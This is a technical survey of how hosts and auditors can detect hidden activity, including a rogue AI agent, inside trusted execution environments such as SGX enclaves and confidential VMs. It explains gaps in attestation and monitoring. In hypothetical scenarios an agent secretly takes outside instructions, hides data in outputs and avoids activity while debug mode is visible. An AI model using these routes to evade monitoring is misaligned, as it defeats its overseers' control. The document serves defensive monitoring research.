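# Inspecting trusted execution environments from outside to find hidden agent activity

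## What a trusted execution environment hides, and from whom

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer whose memory the hardware shields from the machine's other software, including the operating system. TEEs matter most in cloud computing, where a company runs its programs on somebody else's machines. The company that deploys code in a TEE is the TEE's owner. The host is the underlying machine and the operating system or hypervisor that manages it. A hypervisor is software that creates virtual machines, schedules them on the processors and supplies them with memory, and it can normally read everything they hold. It can't read a TEE's memory, so a hospital, for instance, can process patient records in a rented data centre without trusting the staff who administer the servers.

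The host's operator cannot read anything in the protected memory, including an intruder's program or the work of an AI agent that has started on something nobody assigned it. How much an outsider can still learn depends on how the protection works, which differs among the main products.

### How the hardware shields memory

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), on sale since 2015, create enclaves, which are TEEs that each hold part of one application. The developer moves the sensitive code and data into the enclave and leaves the rest as an ordinary program. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) explains that enclave pages sit in a special region of memory, that an encryption engine in the processor encrypts them with keys no software can obtain, and that the processor stops all software outside the enclave, however privileged, from reading or writing them.

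A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, that the hardware protects. AMD's version is SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging). *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer from the company Confidential.ai, explains it starting from the hardware. A small security processor on the chip generates a separate key for each CVM. The memory controller, the circuit through which data passes between the processor and the memory chips, encrypts data on its way to memory. Data in the processor's registers and caches stays unencrypted. Each memory request carries a tag that identifies the virtual machine it came from, and the controller uses the tag to pick the key. A hypervisor that reads the CVM's private memory therefore gets ciphertext. On current chips the operator can switch on a feature that withholds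 even the ciphertext. The processor also encrypts the CVM's registers each time the hypervisor takes over from it.

Encryption alone would not stop the hypervisor from tampering with the CVM's memory, because the hypervisor decides which physical page backs each address the CVM uses. It could restore an old copy of a page without being able to read it. SEV-SNP therefore adds a table that records the owner of each 4-kilobyte page of physical memory and the address where the page should appear. The processor checks this table whenever the CVM accesses its private memory and whenever the hypervisor writes to memory, so the CVM either reads the value it last wrote or receives an exception. As a result, an inspector who controls the hypervisor can neither read the kernel inside the CVM nor plant a monitoring hook in it.

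Intel's equivalent for virtual machines is TDX (Trust Domain Extensions). It also encrypts each CVM's memory with a separate key, but relies more on access checks. In the first version, which Cheng and colleagues describe, the hardware keeps an ownership bit for every 64-byte line of memory. If the hypervisor reads a line that belongs to a CVM, it receives zeros. If the hypervisor writes to such a line, the write succeeds and clears the bit. When the CVM next reads that line, the processor halts the CVM and the TDX module bars it from running again. The TDX module is an Intel-signed program that sits between the hypervisor and the CVM and manages the address tables for private memory.

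The host still schedules the CVM on the processors, supplies physical memory, runs the disks and network cards, and can pause the CVM, deprive it of resources or kill it at any time. It can see when the CVM hands back control and the general reason. It can also read any page that the CVM deliberately shares, which is how data reaches the devices, so a careful owner encrypts that data in software first. The host's view of this activity gives it side channels, which are indirect traces, such as timing or memory-access patterns, from which an observer can infer the content of a computation. Asad and colleagues place these outside SEV-SNP's guarantees. Google's review of TDX 1.5 acknowledged the risk of leaks of memory-access patterns but left them out of scope.

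In most clouds, the company that runs the hypervisor also owns the building. SEV-SNP is designed to protect a virtual machine even if all of that company's software is malicious, but it relies on the company not attaching probes to the memory bus. It also relies on AMD being honest and competent, and on the virtual machine owner's code being sound.

### Remote attestation

An owner who has never seen the machine needs evidence that the TEE's protection is on and that the right code is inside it. Remote attestation provides this evidence through a hardware-signed report, which lets a distant party check which code the host loaded into the TEE. It relies on cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints of data that change if a single bit changes. Cheng and colleagues describe the process on TDX as follows.

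1. While the hypervisor builds the CVM, the TDX module hashes the initial memory pages into a launch measurement, and locks it before the CVM starts.
2. The remote party sends a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
3. Software inside the CVM asks the TDX module for a report. The report contains the measurement, the versions of the security firmware and the random number, and the processor authenticates it with a key that never leaves the chip.
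4. A special SGX enclave on the same machine checks the report and signs it with a key whose certificate leads back to Intel.
5. The remote party checks the chain of signatures, makes sure that Intel has revoked none of the keys and that the firmware is up to date, finds its own random number, and compares the measurement with the value it expected.

SEV-SNP follows a similar plan, with AMD's security processor doing the signing. Its launch measurement is a chain. Write D for the running digest, h for the hash of a page's contents, a for the address where the page goes, t for its type and p for its access permissions. For each page i the security processor then computes

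D(i) = SHA-384( D(i−1), h(i), a(i), t(i), p(i) ),

where SHA-384 is a standard hash function. Loading the same pages in another order, or at other addresses, gives a different final value. The comparison is only as good as the expected value on the other side of it. To have one, the verifier must know every component of the image and be able to rebuild each of them byte for byte, since a stray timestamp in one binary changes the result. Without that, the measurement is a number with nothing to compare it to.

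The chain ends at launch. Asad and colleagues report that in a typical SEV-SNP launch it covers the virtual firmware, the operating system kernel with its start-up files and settings, and the initial state of the processor. It leaves out file systems that the CVM mounts later, code that it downloads, and every change to its memory while it runs. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025), a study of the large cloud providers' CVM services, notes that the measurement typically includes only the virtual firmware, unless the provider uses an extra mechanism that passes the kernel's hashes into it. It also concludes that all the major providers keep control of critical parts of the trusted software, so the customer must rely on the party that the TEE was meant to exclude.

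Suppose an owner launches a CVM at noon and the attestation report matches. At 12:40, someone exploits a bug in the web server inside and installs a program. At 1:00, the owner requests a fresh report with a new random number. The signature is valid and the launch measurement is unchanged. The report is accurate, because the measurement describes what the host loaded at noon and the processor has not measured the memory since. Hashing the memory again at 1:00 would not help much, because a healthy program constantly rewrites its working memory and nobody could predict the correct hash.

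TDX offers a partial remedy. Each CVM has four run-time registers that software inside it can extend but not overwrite. Extending a register sets its value to the hash of the old value joined to the new entry. If the kernel records every program there before starting it, later code cannot erase the record. Eisoldt and colleagues mention run-time integrity monitoring as a use for one of the registers. But the kernel has to do the recording, so an attacker who takes over the kernel can stop it. And if an attacker injects code into a program that is already recorded, the kernel adds no new entry.

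The hash in an attestation report identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does, so a report on an image with a back door will still be accurate. Attestation also depends on the vendor's signing keys staying secret. This failed on some first-generation SEV-SNP chips, from which researchers extracted enough secret data to forge reports.

### Introspection, and why encryption stops it

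Introspection means reading the memory and registers of a running program or virtual machine from a position that the program or machine does not control. The hypervisor has that position by default with an ordinary virtual machine. *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023), a report by Google engineers, starts from the fact that a hosting environment can inspect and modify a virtual machine's memory and processor state while it runs. Defenders use this access to monitor virtual machines from the hypervisor, because malware that captures a machine's kernel can switch off the antivirus program running on top of it but does not have that control over a monitor in the hypervisor.

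The monitor's position keeps it safe but leaves it without the operating system's help. It can read the raw bytes in physical memory, but it has no list of processes or table of network connections. To reconstruct the process list, it reads the control register that points to the virtual machine's page tables, and uses those tables to translate the kernel's addresses into physical ones. It finds the first process record at an address known for that build of the kernel, then follows pointers from record to record, reading names, identifiers and open files at known offsets in each. To find network connections, it has to follow pointers through other kernel structures.

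Specialists call this distance between bytes and meaning the semantic gap. It causes problems even when nothing is trying to hide, because the layout of the records changes between kernel versions and the monitor needs a map that fits the exact build. Pointers may also change while the monitor is following them, since the virtual machine keeps running, so tools often pause the machine or work from a snapshot, a copy of some or all of its memory at one moment. Malware with kernel rights can make the problem worse by unlinking its own record from the list. A monitor that follows the pointers then misses it, and finding it requires searching all of memory for anything shaped like a process record.

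On a CVM the procedure fails at the first step. The control register is in the encrypted save area, and the page tables and process records are in encrypted memory. The hypervisor can still pause the machine and copy its pages, but the copy contains zeros on TDX and, at best, ciphertext on SEV-SNP. Better knowledge of kernel layouts doesn't help, because the hypervisor can't read the bytes those layouts describe.

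### Debug modes

The host can get around this by launching a CVM in an officially supported debug mode that leaves it readable. Aktas and colleagues explain that on TDX, the debug attribute lets the hypervisor make calls that read and write all of the CVM's memory and much of its processor state. Ordinary introspection then works again. The September 2025 edition of Intel's TDX specification still includes this mode, under the name "Off-TD Debug" (Intel, 2025).

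Since the host carries out the launch, a dishonest host could set the attribute without telling the owner, but the owner can check it through attestation. Intel's white paper on TDX lists the debug attributes among the contents of the attestation report, and Aktas and colleagues add that nobody can change them during the CVM's life. An owner who finds the attribute set should assume the host controls the CVM and send it no secrets. The Google team looked for ways to reach the debug functions on a CVM launched without the attribute and found none, though they considered the bit that stores it an attractive target for memory corruption. SEV-SNP has a corresponding debug bit in its launch policy. With SEV-SNP, the owner can also sign the expected policy and measurement in advance, and the security processor aborts any launch that doesn't match them.

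Debug mode is a crude way to find hidden activity. It exposes everything to the host, including customers' data, and because the host can write to the memory as well as read it, anything found there is weak evidence against the owner. An inspector also cannot turn it on when suspicion arises, because the CVM has to restart in debug mode, which erases the suspect memory. Software inside a CVM can also request its attestation report, so a hostile program with sufficient rights could check for the debug attribute and avoid hostile activity while it is set.

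### What may be hidden, and who is looking

"Hidden agent activity" covers three situations. In the first, an intruder's code arrives after launch, through a software bug or a stolen password, and the owner wants to find it as much as anyone does. In the second, the owner is hiding an undeclared program that may have been in the image from the start. For example, a firm tells a regulator that its CVM filters payments for fraud, but the CVM also does something else. Attestation then helps only someone who knows what measurement the declared software alone would give. In the third, an AI agent acts outside its task. The software may be exactly what the owner declared, so the measurement matches even if the agent responded to its inputs by writing and running a script, or by opening a connection that its task did not call for. The owner may know no more about this than an outsider does.

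Inspectors, meaning anyone who wants to know what runs in a TEE, differ in what they can control and see. The owner decides what goes into the image and can use attestation to confirm that the host loaded it. The host's operator controls the machine and can see what resources the CVM uses, but doesn't control what is in the image. An outside auditor controls neither the image nor the machine, and relies on what the owner and operator provide and on the processor vendor's signature.

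Inspection therefore depends heavily on whether the owner helps. Cooperative inspection requires the owner to have built support for it into the TEE, such as a monitoring program that reports on the other programs. Without that support, inspection is uncooperative, and the inspector must rely on the operator's records of processor time, memory and traffic, on side channels, or on breaching the TEE's shield.

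An accounting firm might rent a CVM for an AI agent that sorts invoices, and include a monitor that sends out a list of running programs every minute. If an intruder installs a cryptocurrency miner, the firm will see it on the list unless the intruder has also taken control of the monitor or the kernel it relies on. But if the firm runs the miner itself, against the cloud provider's terms, the provider can't rely on the monitor, because the firm wrote it and can leave the miner off the list. The provider can still read its own records without the firm's help. These would show processors running at full load all night for a job that should take minutes, but they would look much the same if the agent were working through a year's backlog of invoices.

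An auditor could partly restore confidence in the monitor by demanding its source code, rebuilding the whole image and comparing the measurement with the attested one. A match would show that an honest monitor was in place at launch, but not whether anyone tampered with it later. If the auditor relies on the provider's records instead, it has to trust the provider and allow for collusion, in which the host and hostile code in the TEE secretly cooperate to defeat an inspection.

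## Malicious enclaves on Intel SGX and how a host can detect them

An SGX enclave always sits inside an ordinary program, its host application, which loads it and shares a range of memory addresses with it. The enclave can't make system calls, which are requests for the operating system to do things like open a file, send data or start another program. It has to call functions in the application that make these requests for it. The developer declares these outward functions in advance, along with the inward functions through which the application runs code in the enclave. An inspector who can't read the enclave can therefore still read the software around it. People disagreed for some years about how useful this is.

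### Whether an enclave can do more harm than an ordinary program

*Practical Enclave Malware with Intel SGX* (Schwarz, Weiser and Gruss, 2019) reviews and disputes earlier claims that enclaves pose little added danger. Victor Costan and Srinivas Devadas, who published a technical account of SGX in 2016, had argued that an enclave can do no more harm than an ordinary application process. Reviewers at a security conference the same year called enclave programs "severely limited compared to normal programs" because they cannot make system calls. A 2018 overview of SGX concluded that analysing an application reveals a lot about what its enclave can do.

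The early examples of enclave malware fitted this view. *The Wolf In SGX Clothing*, Marion Marschalek's 2018 talk at TROOPERS, described SGX as a blind spot for people who hunt intruders. But her malicious enclave relied on a function in the application around it that forwarded any system call the enclave requested, and anyone who read the application could have found that function. *Malware Guard Extension* (2017), by Schwarz, Weiser and colleagues, presented an enclave that could steal secrets from neighbouring enclaves through side channels, but it didn't show an enclave taking over an application that wasn't built to help it.

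Schwarz, Weiser and Gruss accepted Costan and Devadas's claim, but replied that most malware already does its damage from an ordinary application process, so a limit at that level offers little reassurance. They rejected the further inference that the application's declared functions limit what the enclave can do. Under SGX, the enclave can read and write all of the application's memory, while the application cannot access the enclave's. Intel chose this arrangement so that the two could exchange data easily.

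Their attack, SGX-ROP, exploits that one-sidedness. It uses return-oriented programming (ROP), a known technique that makes a program misbehave by running fragments of its own code in an order the attacker chose. The enclave examined the application's memory without causing the faults that would have alerted the operating system. It then altered the application's data so that the application later carried out the attacker's instructions with its own permissions.

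To demonstrate the attack, Schwarz and colleagues wrote a harmless application, switched on three standard defences against attacks of this kind, and gave the enclave no functions for calling out to the application. The application also gave the enclave no addresses that would have helped it locate things in memory. The enclave still made the application create a file and display a ransom message, in 20.8 seconds on average, and the application then carried on as normal. (Real ransomware would have encrypted the user's files.) The attack didn't depend on a bug in the application. The operating system could not have noticed the enclave's search through memory from the processor's performance counters, because most of them stop counting while an enclave runs, and Schwarz and colleagues confirmed that the relevant ones do.

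After this result, reading the application's source code and its list of declared functions is no longer enough to establish what an enclave might do. But the enclave gained only the application's rights, so Costan and Devadas's original claim still holds. When the application writes files on the enclave's behalf, the operating system can detect those writes like any others. It will attribute them to the application, though, which gives whoever wrote the enclave some deniability.

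Intel originally required developers to obtain an approved signing key before running an enclave in release mode, where all the protections apply. Schwarz and colleagues argue that this requirement is a weak filter against malicious enclaves. Intel approves the keys but doesn't examine the enclaves signed with them, and a student had told the researchers how easy it was to get one. A later version of SGX lets the machine's owner approve enclaves without Intel. An attacker can also submit a harmless-looking loader that fetches and decrypts its payload inside the enclave after launch, when remote attestation no longer covers it either. *Dispelling Myths Around SGX Malware*, an explainer on a security vendor's site, repeats the point about keys and adds that an intruder on a developer's machine can insert code into an enclave that the developer then unknowingly signs.

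### Watching for traces of an attack

Neither the signature nor the application's code shows whether an enclave is malicious, but an inspector can watch the enclave run and look for traces that an attack leaves outside it. In *See through Walls*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) designed SGX-Bouncer, a detector that does this. They first identified three interfaces through which an enclave interacts with the rest of the machine.

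An enclave shares caches and memory chips with every other program on the machine. The *Malware Guard Extension* enclave exploited this, since a program can learn about its neighbours' activity from the way they disturb a shared cache. An enclave can also access the virtual memory of its host application, which SGX-ROP searched and altered. Finally, an enclave can misuse the transitions when a thread enters and leaves it. A well-behaved enclave returns the thread to the place the application expects, but SGX lets the enclave pick the address, so a hostile enclave can send the thread somewhere else.

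Zhang and colleagues identified seven attack vectors across these interfaces. SGX-Bouncer looks for them by combining several kinds of side-channel observation with features specific to SGX. The host uses side channels to watch an enclave it suspects, whereas earlier research had mostly treated them as a way for a hostile host to steal an honest enclave's secrets. Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on existing malicious SGX applications and concluded that it could effectively detect various kinds of abnormal behaviour.

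That evidence covers known attacks, so it supports less confidence about attacks the designers hadn't seen. Honest software may also trigger false alarms in a detector like this. A database that scans a large table will push other programs' data out of the cache too, and the detector has to distinguish that from spying. The harm from a given false alarm rate depends on how rare malicious enclaves are, since most alarms may be false when almost every enclave is honest.

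Some researchers had earlier proposed detecting malicious enclaves by their input and output. Weiser, Mayr and colleagues (2019) objected in *SGXJail* that this would produce both false alarms and missed attacks, and they cited Marschalek's judgment that tracing all of an enclave's traffic is infeasible in practice. They were also sceptical of putting a malware scanner inside the enclave, because somebody would have to choose the scanner, keep it up to date, and make sure it didn't leak the enclave's secrets.

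Side-channel monitoring also puts customers' privacy at risk, even though the inspector never reads the enclave's memory. The cache and page-access traces that reveal an attack also reveal information about honest computations. An operator permitted to run such a detector therefore collects traces it could use to infer customers' data, and customers have to trust it to use them only to detect malware.

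### What ordinary memory reveals about an enclave

A detector must be running when the attack happens. An investigator who arrives later may have only a copy of the machine's ordinary memory, in which the enclave's contents can't be read. *The evidence beyond the wall* (Toffalini, Oliveri and colleagues, 2021) shows how much such an investigator can still learn and presents tools to extract it.

Much of the evidence is in the operating system's kernel, which allocates an enclave's pages but doesn't control what the enclave holds. To manage these pages, the SGX driver has to keep records. On Linux with Intel's drivers, these records show which process contains an enclave, where it starts and ends, which pages belong to it, and whether it is in debug mode. One of the drivers also tracks "zombie" enclaves, which no longer have a process but still occupy memory. If the investigator doesn't recognise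 the machine's driver, the tools look instead for the special flags that the kernel puts on enclave pages. When Toffalini and colleagues tested this method, they found every enclave but also wrongly reported enclaves in three ordinary processes, in part because graphics cards and other devices use memory with similar flags.

The host can learn more from the process around the enclave. The access permissions on the enclave's pages show how much executable code it holds, where it keeps its data and, if it uses the standard layout, where the records for each thread are. The declared functions are the most informative. Most developers build enclaves with a framework that generates the connecting code, so this code follows predictable patterns and a tool can find the tables of inward and outward functions. An outward function that opens a network connection or writes a file is a clue to what the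 enclave is for.

Toffalini and colleagues tested the method on 45 enclaves, using a physical machine and a virtual machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Forty enclaves were samples from six development frameworks, three came with a commercial product called Conclave, and two were malicious enclaves that researchers had published. The tools found every inward and outward function with no false positives. Analysis took about four minutes per memory copy on average, ranging from roughly nine seconds to half an hour. Conclave took the longest, and the analysts first had to point the tool to the right library by hand. All the enclaves ran in debug mode, and the team simulated release mode by ignoring the enclaves' contents. That seems fair, because the records outside the enclave are the same in both modes apart from the debug flag.

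One of the two malicious samples was SGX-ROP. The tools showed an unexpected process containing an enclave whose only function for calling code outside it printed text. An enclave with no way to use the operating system is odd, but that proves little. The proof came from an existing forensic tool that searches for code-reuse attacks. It found a planted sequence of instructions in the application's own memory that included calls to write files, and a further check showed that someone had tampered with the application's saved return address.

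The other sample, SnakeGX, was harder to suspect. It takes over a legitimate enclave, here one belonging to an encrypted-database plug-in, and uses it to send out cryptographic keys on demand. The investigators found no unexpected enclave, the declared functions matched the plug-in's specification, and the database worked properly. In Toffalini and colleagues' scenario, the machine's owner orders an investigation only after noticing unusual outgoing traffic. The search for planted code then finds the attack, again in ordinary memory.

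In both cases the investigators succeeded because they copied the application's memory while it still held something the enclave had left there. Schwarz and colleagues point out that the planted instructions in SGX-ROP can erase themselves after they run. A snapshot taken after that would show only an enclave with an unusually short list of functions.

The list of functions is also much less informative when a framework wraps a whole unmodified program in an enclave and gives it a general-purpose connection to the operating system. Graphene and SGX-LKL are two such frameworks. The nine Graphene samples in the study each had one inward function and 40 outward ones, and the four SGX-LKL samples each had one inward function and 17 outward ones. An investigator who finds such an interface learns which framework the developer used but very little about the program. This matters for hidden agent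 activity because somebody who wanted to run an AI agent in an enclave would probably wrap existing software rather than rewrite it around a handful of narrow functions.

The enclave's file on disk may not help either. Intel supplies a tool that lets developers encrypt an enclave's code when they build it, so that the code is readable only inside the protected memory. The investigator must then read that memory, which requires debug mode, a processor flaw or a more privileged position on the machine. Debug mode might be more common among malicious enclaves than one would expect. Toffalini and colleagues repeat an argument from earlier work that criminals have a reason to prefer it, since it spares them from identifying themselves to Intel, and ordinary antivirus software doesn't use the special instruction that reads debug enclaves.

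A full memory copy also compromises privacy, because it contains the readable data of every ordinary program on the machine. The investigator therefore sees far more of those programs' data than of the suspected enclave's.

### Confining an enclave without reading it

Instead of detecting malicious enclaves, a host can make their attacks impossible. It then doesn't need to tell hostile enclaves from honest ones. It can apply the same restrictions to both, because an honest enclave has no need to search the application's memory or return to an undeclared address. Weiser and colleagues took this approach with SGXJail, which they presented as the first practical defence against enclave malware.

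SGXJail moves the enclave out of the application and into a separate sandbox process. The operating system keeps processes out of each other's memory, so the only memory the enclave can read and write outside itself is the sandbox's. The two processes pass the declared function calls through a small region of shared memory. SGXJail doesn't try to prevent the enclave from hijacking the sandbox, but a hijacked sandbox can do almost nothing because SGXJail makes the operating system reject all but two kinds of system call from it, one for coordinating with the application and one for shutting down.

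SGXJail slows calls that cross the enclave boundary. A call into the enclave took about 22,100 processor cycles with SGXJail, against 15,600 without it. Work that stays inside the enclave runs at full speed. The developer has to recompile the application, but the enclave needs no changes unless it relied on exchanging unchecked memory addresses with the application. Weiser and colleagues also proposed a hardware version with almost no overhead, which would require Intel to change how SGX works.

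In *SGXLock*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) aimed for the same barrier without the second process, which they considered a poor fit for applications with many enclaves or threads. SGXLock uses a feature of recent Intel processors that lets a program label its memory pages with one of 16 keys and switch a thread's access to each key on or off. It puts the application's pages under one key and the enclave's pages, along with a buffer for exchanging data, under another. Just before a thread enters the enclave, the application switches off that thread's access to the application's pages, and restores it when the thread returns.

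The keys control reading and writing but don't stop a thread from jumping to an undeclared address as it leaves the enclave. To catch these jumps, Chen and colleagues used a debugging feature that makes the processor pause after every instruction. When an enclave is not in debug mode, the processor treats the whole visit to it as one instruction, so it pauses immediately after the exit. SGXLock then checks that the thread has come out at the agreed place and with its record of the application's state intact.

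The two teams measured different workloads, so their overhead figures can't be used to rank the systems. The SGXLock figures come from a preprint of the same work, *Towards Efficiently Establishing Mutual Distrust Between Host Application and Enclave for SGX* (2020), and the published version also reports an overhead below 4%.

| Workload | System | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| Computation entirely inside the enclave | SGXJail | None |
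| Up to 10,000 outward calls per second of enclave work | SGXJail | Under 3% |
| 50,000 outward calls per second of enclave work | SGXJail | About 11% |
| Frequent writing of protected files | SGXJail | About 20% |
| Machine-learning service | SGXLock | 0.84% on average |
| Relational database | SGXLock | 1.26% on average |
| Secure web server | SGXLock | 3.98% on average |

SGXLock does need to know whether the enclave contains the processor instruction that changes a program's access to the memory keys, because an enclave could use it to unlock the application's pages again. Chen and colleagues therefore scan the enclave's readable code for this instruction before launch. The host can't see code that the enclave decrypts or downloads later, so they also require a short checking routine inside the enclave. The host never lets an enclave page be both writable and executable, so new code can't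 run until the host changes the page's permissions, which it does only after the routine has searched the page for the instruction. The routine returns a single bit indicating whether the page passed.

This is a small-scale form of cooperative inspection. The enclave's author gives up almost no privacy, because the host learns only one bit about the code. Before launch, the host can confirm that the routine is present and that the host can call it. The method works because the routine only has to look for a fixed sequence of three bytes, which it can do by reading through a page. Nobody can write a comparable search for code that is doing something other than its declared task.

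Both barriers assume that the defenders can trust the operating system and the application. This suits a company that embeds another firm's enclave in its own application, but it suits a cloud provider less well when a customer wrote both the enclave and the application, because the application's developer decides whether to use SGXJail. Weiser and colleagues suggest that an administrator could impose it on every application on a machine by replacing the shared libraries that applications use to load enclaves. Even then, the customer would have written the list of declared functions and could have put anything on it.

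### An enclave that only computes and communicates

These methods all concern attacks on the application, neighbouring enclaves or the machine, but an undeclared program may have no reason to attack any of them. Weiser and colleagues state that SGXJail does not address the misuse of computing power, such as cryptocurrency mining. They also exclude enclaves that do harm through functions the application should not have allowed. Chen and colleagues also exclude attacks through the declared interface.

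Suppose a publisher embeds a supplier's translation enclave in its software. The interface lets the publisher pass in a document and get a translation back, and lets the enclave contact the supplier's server to update its vocabulary. The supplier has also put an AI agent in the enclave. When there is little to translate, the agent takes instructions over the vocabulary connection, works on another job, and sends back encrypted results.

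SGXJail and SGXLock would let all of this through, because the agent stays within the enclave's memory and uses only declared functions. SGX-Bouncer might detect nothing improper at any of the three interfaces, because the agent isn't spying on the cache, searching the application's memory or leaving the enclave at the wrong address. A forensic investigator would find no planted instructions in the application, and would find an outward function for network traffic, as the supplier's documentation led them to expect.

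The host would still have some evidence. Toffalini and colleagues observe that even an enclave that gathers information purely through side channels must use either an outward function or planted code to send it off the machine. The same limit applies to the translation enclave, whose messages have to pass through the application and the operating system, which can record when the enclave sends them, how large they are and where they go. The operating system can also measure how much processor time the enclave's threads use, but a heavy load is as ambiguous here as it was for the accounting firm's CVM.

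An enclave's memory use is another clue, though only for some agents. An agent that runs a large language model inside the enclave would occupy gigabytes of memory, which the kernel's records would show, but one that queries a model on another machine could fit in a small fraction of that.

The publisher's best option is probably to shrink the interface. If it removes the network function and delivers vocabulary updates itself, the agent can no longer contact the supplier directly. Confinement then becomes useful again, because it stops the enclave from regaining network access through an attack like SGX-ROP. The agent can still compute, and it can still hide a little data in the one output the enclave must be allowed to return, for instance by choosing between two equally good translations. How far a host can shrink an interface depends on what the honest service needs, and a service whose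 declared job is to browse the web or answer customers' email needs a broad one.

### Demonstrations and cases in the wild

Security researcher Joanna Rutkowska described the loader trick for enclave malware in blog posts in 2013, two years before Intel sold its first SGX processors. Researchers published the attacks that followed as warnings: the spying enclave of 2017, Marschalek's ransomware in 2018, SGX-ROP in 2019 and SnakeGX in 2021. Weiser and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they had seen proofs of concept and expected real attacks to follow. Two years later, the only malicious enclaves in Toffalini and colleagues' collection were SGX-ROP and SnakeGX.

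Windows has its own kind of enclave, which relies on virtualisation-based security (VBS). The hypervisor, rather than encryption by the processor, keeps the rest of the system out of a VBS enclave's memory. In another demonstration, the security company Akamai showed in 2025 how malware could use VBS enclaves to hide its code from security software. An inspector has one advantage with VBS enclaves, because they do not shut out whoever controls the hypervisor, whereas SGX shuts out everyone but the processor.

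The lack of criminal cases among these examples is only moderately reassuring. Antivirus software can't scan an SGX enclave, so well-made malware inside one could go unnoticed for longer than ordinary malware. But malware has to act to be useful to a criminal, and a victim whose files have been encrypted will notice even if the encryption key is hidden in an enclave. Criminals also have simpler ways to evade detection that work on any machine. An enclave that quietly computes for its owner has no such victim to notice it, so the absence of reported attacks is almost no evidence of how common such enclaves are.

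## Reading live enclave memory from a more privileged processor mode

SGX blocks all outside access to an enclave's memory, so the owner's diagnostic tools can't inspect it even after an intruder exploits a bug in the enclave. The owner couldn't rely on a function built into the enclave to send out its memory on request, because all the code in an enclave has the same rights, and an intruder who controls one part of it can make that function return false data. A hostile kernel on the host could also pass the request to an uncompromised copy of the enclave on another machine. Attestation doesn't rule out either attack, because it describes the enclave at launch and doesn't show where it is running.

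*SMILE* (Zhou, Ding and Zhang, 2022) describes a system that deals with both problems. The system must ensure that the bytes reaching the owner come from the right enclave on the right machine and that corrupted code in the enclave cannot fake them, without making the enclave's secrets any easier to steal.

### System Management Mode

SMILE depends on System Management Mode (SMM), a highly privileged mode of Intel and AMD x86 processors. Computer manufacturers use it for jobs such as power management. Its code occupies a reserved area of memory that neither the operating system nor the hypervisor can read or write, and the machine's firmware accepts that code only if the manufacturer has signed it. A special interrupt switches the processor into SMM. When one core receives the interrupt, all the cores switch together, and the hardware saves each core's state so that it can resume afterwards.

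Code in SMM can read the memory of the kernel and of every ordinary program. It can't read an enclave, because Intel designed SGX to withstand SMM too. SMILE therefore uses SMM to control the machine and leaves the reading to code inside the enclave. A program in SMM stops everything else, checks that the enclave's reading code is intact, and then lets that code run while nothing can interfere with it. (Zhou and colleagues call the SMM program an agent, but it is a short piece of fixed firmware and has nothing to do with AI.)

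### How SMILE checks the enclave and gets its memory out

The enclave's developer must prepare for this by adding four pages to the enclave. The first holds the control record for an extra thread. The second, which the developer fills with random bytes, is where the processor would save that thread's registers if something interrupted it. The third holds a 35-byte piece of code called the anchor, and random bytes fill the rest. The fourth holds the worker, a larger piece of code that reads the enclave's memory. The owner also gives the host a public file from which the SMM program can read what these pages should contain.

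An inspection then goes as follows.

1. The owner sends a request with the enclave's measurement and the memory addresses to read. The host's kernel passes it on and triggers the interrupt, and all the cores enter SMM.
2. The SMM program returns one core to normal operation under a small guard program and holds the others in SMM. The guard lets the enclave use only the anchor page, the random register page and four pages of ordinary memory, three of them blank. It catches any attempt to use another page or to leave the enclave.
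3. The anchor copies its own page and the register page into the blank pages. On another core, the SMM program compares all 8,192 bytes with the expected ones.
4. The SMM program makes the worker's page available. The anchor copies that out as well, and the SMM program compares it.
5. The worker obtains the enclave's measurement from the processor and passes it to the SMM program, which checks it against the owner's request.
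6. The SMM program signs the request, gives the worker the signature and restores access to the whole enclave. The worker reads the requested memory and encrypts it together with the signature, using the owner's public key.
7. The SMM program removes the guard and hands the cores back to the kernel. The encrypted result travels to the owner over the ordinary network, and the owner decrypts it and checks the signature.

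An intruder may still control the rest of the enclave at step 6, but that doesn't help the intruder, because the SMM program has just checked the worker's code and no other thread can run. If a hostile kernel supplies false page tables at the start, the checks fail and the owner gets no result.

### Why an imposter runs out of memory

Anyone with a copy of the enclave's file can read the contents of the anchor and register pages, so a false enclave could store the expected answer and send it back. The guard prevents this by leaving the false enclave no space to store anything.

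The two available pages hold 8,192 bytes, and the answer is also 8,192 bytes long. The genuine anchor can produce the answer because its 35 bytes of instructions are part of it and the other 8,157 random bytes are already in place. An imposter with different instructions has to output the original 35 bytes instead of its own, which takes extra code. If its code is k bytes longer, it has only 8,157 − k bytes left in which to keep 8,157 random bytes, so it must compress them. Random data almost never compresses. The probability that it will shrink by k bytes is approximately

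2^(1 − 8k).

That is about 1 in 128 for a single extra byte, and about 1 in 2 billion for four.

The argument depends on nobody being able to write a dishonest anchor in 35 bytes. Zhou and colleagues wrote their own anchor by hand in ten instructions and explain why each part needs the space it takes, but they acknowledge that they have no proof. Earlier methods of this kind measured how quickly the code replied, on the theory that a dishonest program would be slower. SMILE limits memory instead of time, so its check does not depend on the processor's speed.

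### The time an inspection takes

On a prototype with a four-core Intel desktop processor, a SMILE session took 159.3 microseconds before the worker read anything. Encrypting a fresh key for the owner added 121.7 microseconds, and encrypting the memory with that key added 2.1 microseconds for each 4-kilobyte page. A session that reads r pages therefore takes

281 + 2.1r microseconds.

Nothing else on the machine, including other customers' programs, runs during that time. Intel recommends spending no more than 150 microseconds in System Management Mode (SMM) per interrupt, and even an empty session takes slightly longer.

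Zhou and colleagues worked out the cost for an enclave that runs a file system and has a heap (its main working memory) of 7,192 pages, or about 29 megabytes. Reading it in one session would stop the machine for roughly 15.4 milliseconds, about a hundred times Intel's limit. To shorten each pause, they split the job into sessions that read two pages each. That makes 3,596 sessions, and if every one set up its own key the total would be just over a second. All of them can use the same key, however, so only the first has to pay the 121.7 microseconds. For n pages in sessions of r pages, the total is

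121.7 + 159.3 × n/r + 2.1n microseconds.

With n = 7,192 and r = 2, this gives 121.7 + 572,842.8 + 15,103.2 microseconds, or about 588 milliseconds. Each pause lasts about 163 microseconds, but together the pauses last 38 times as long as the single long one. The 588 milliseconds is calculated from the measured parts; the team didn't run all 3,596 sessions.

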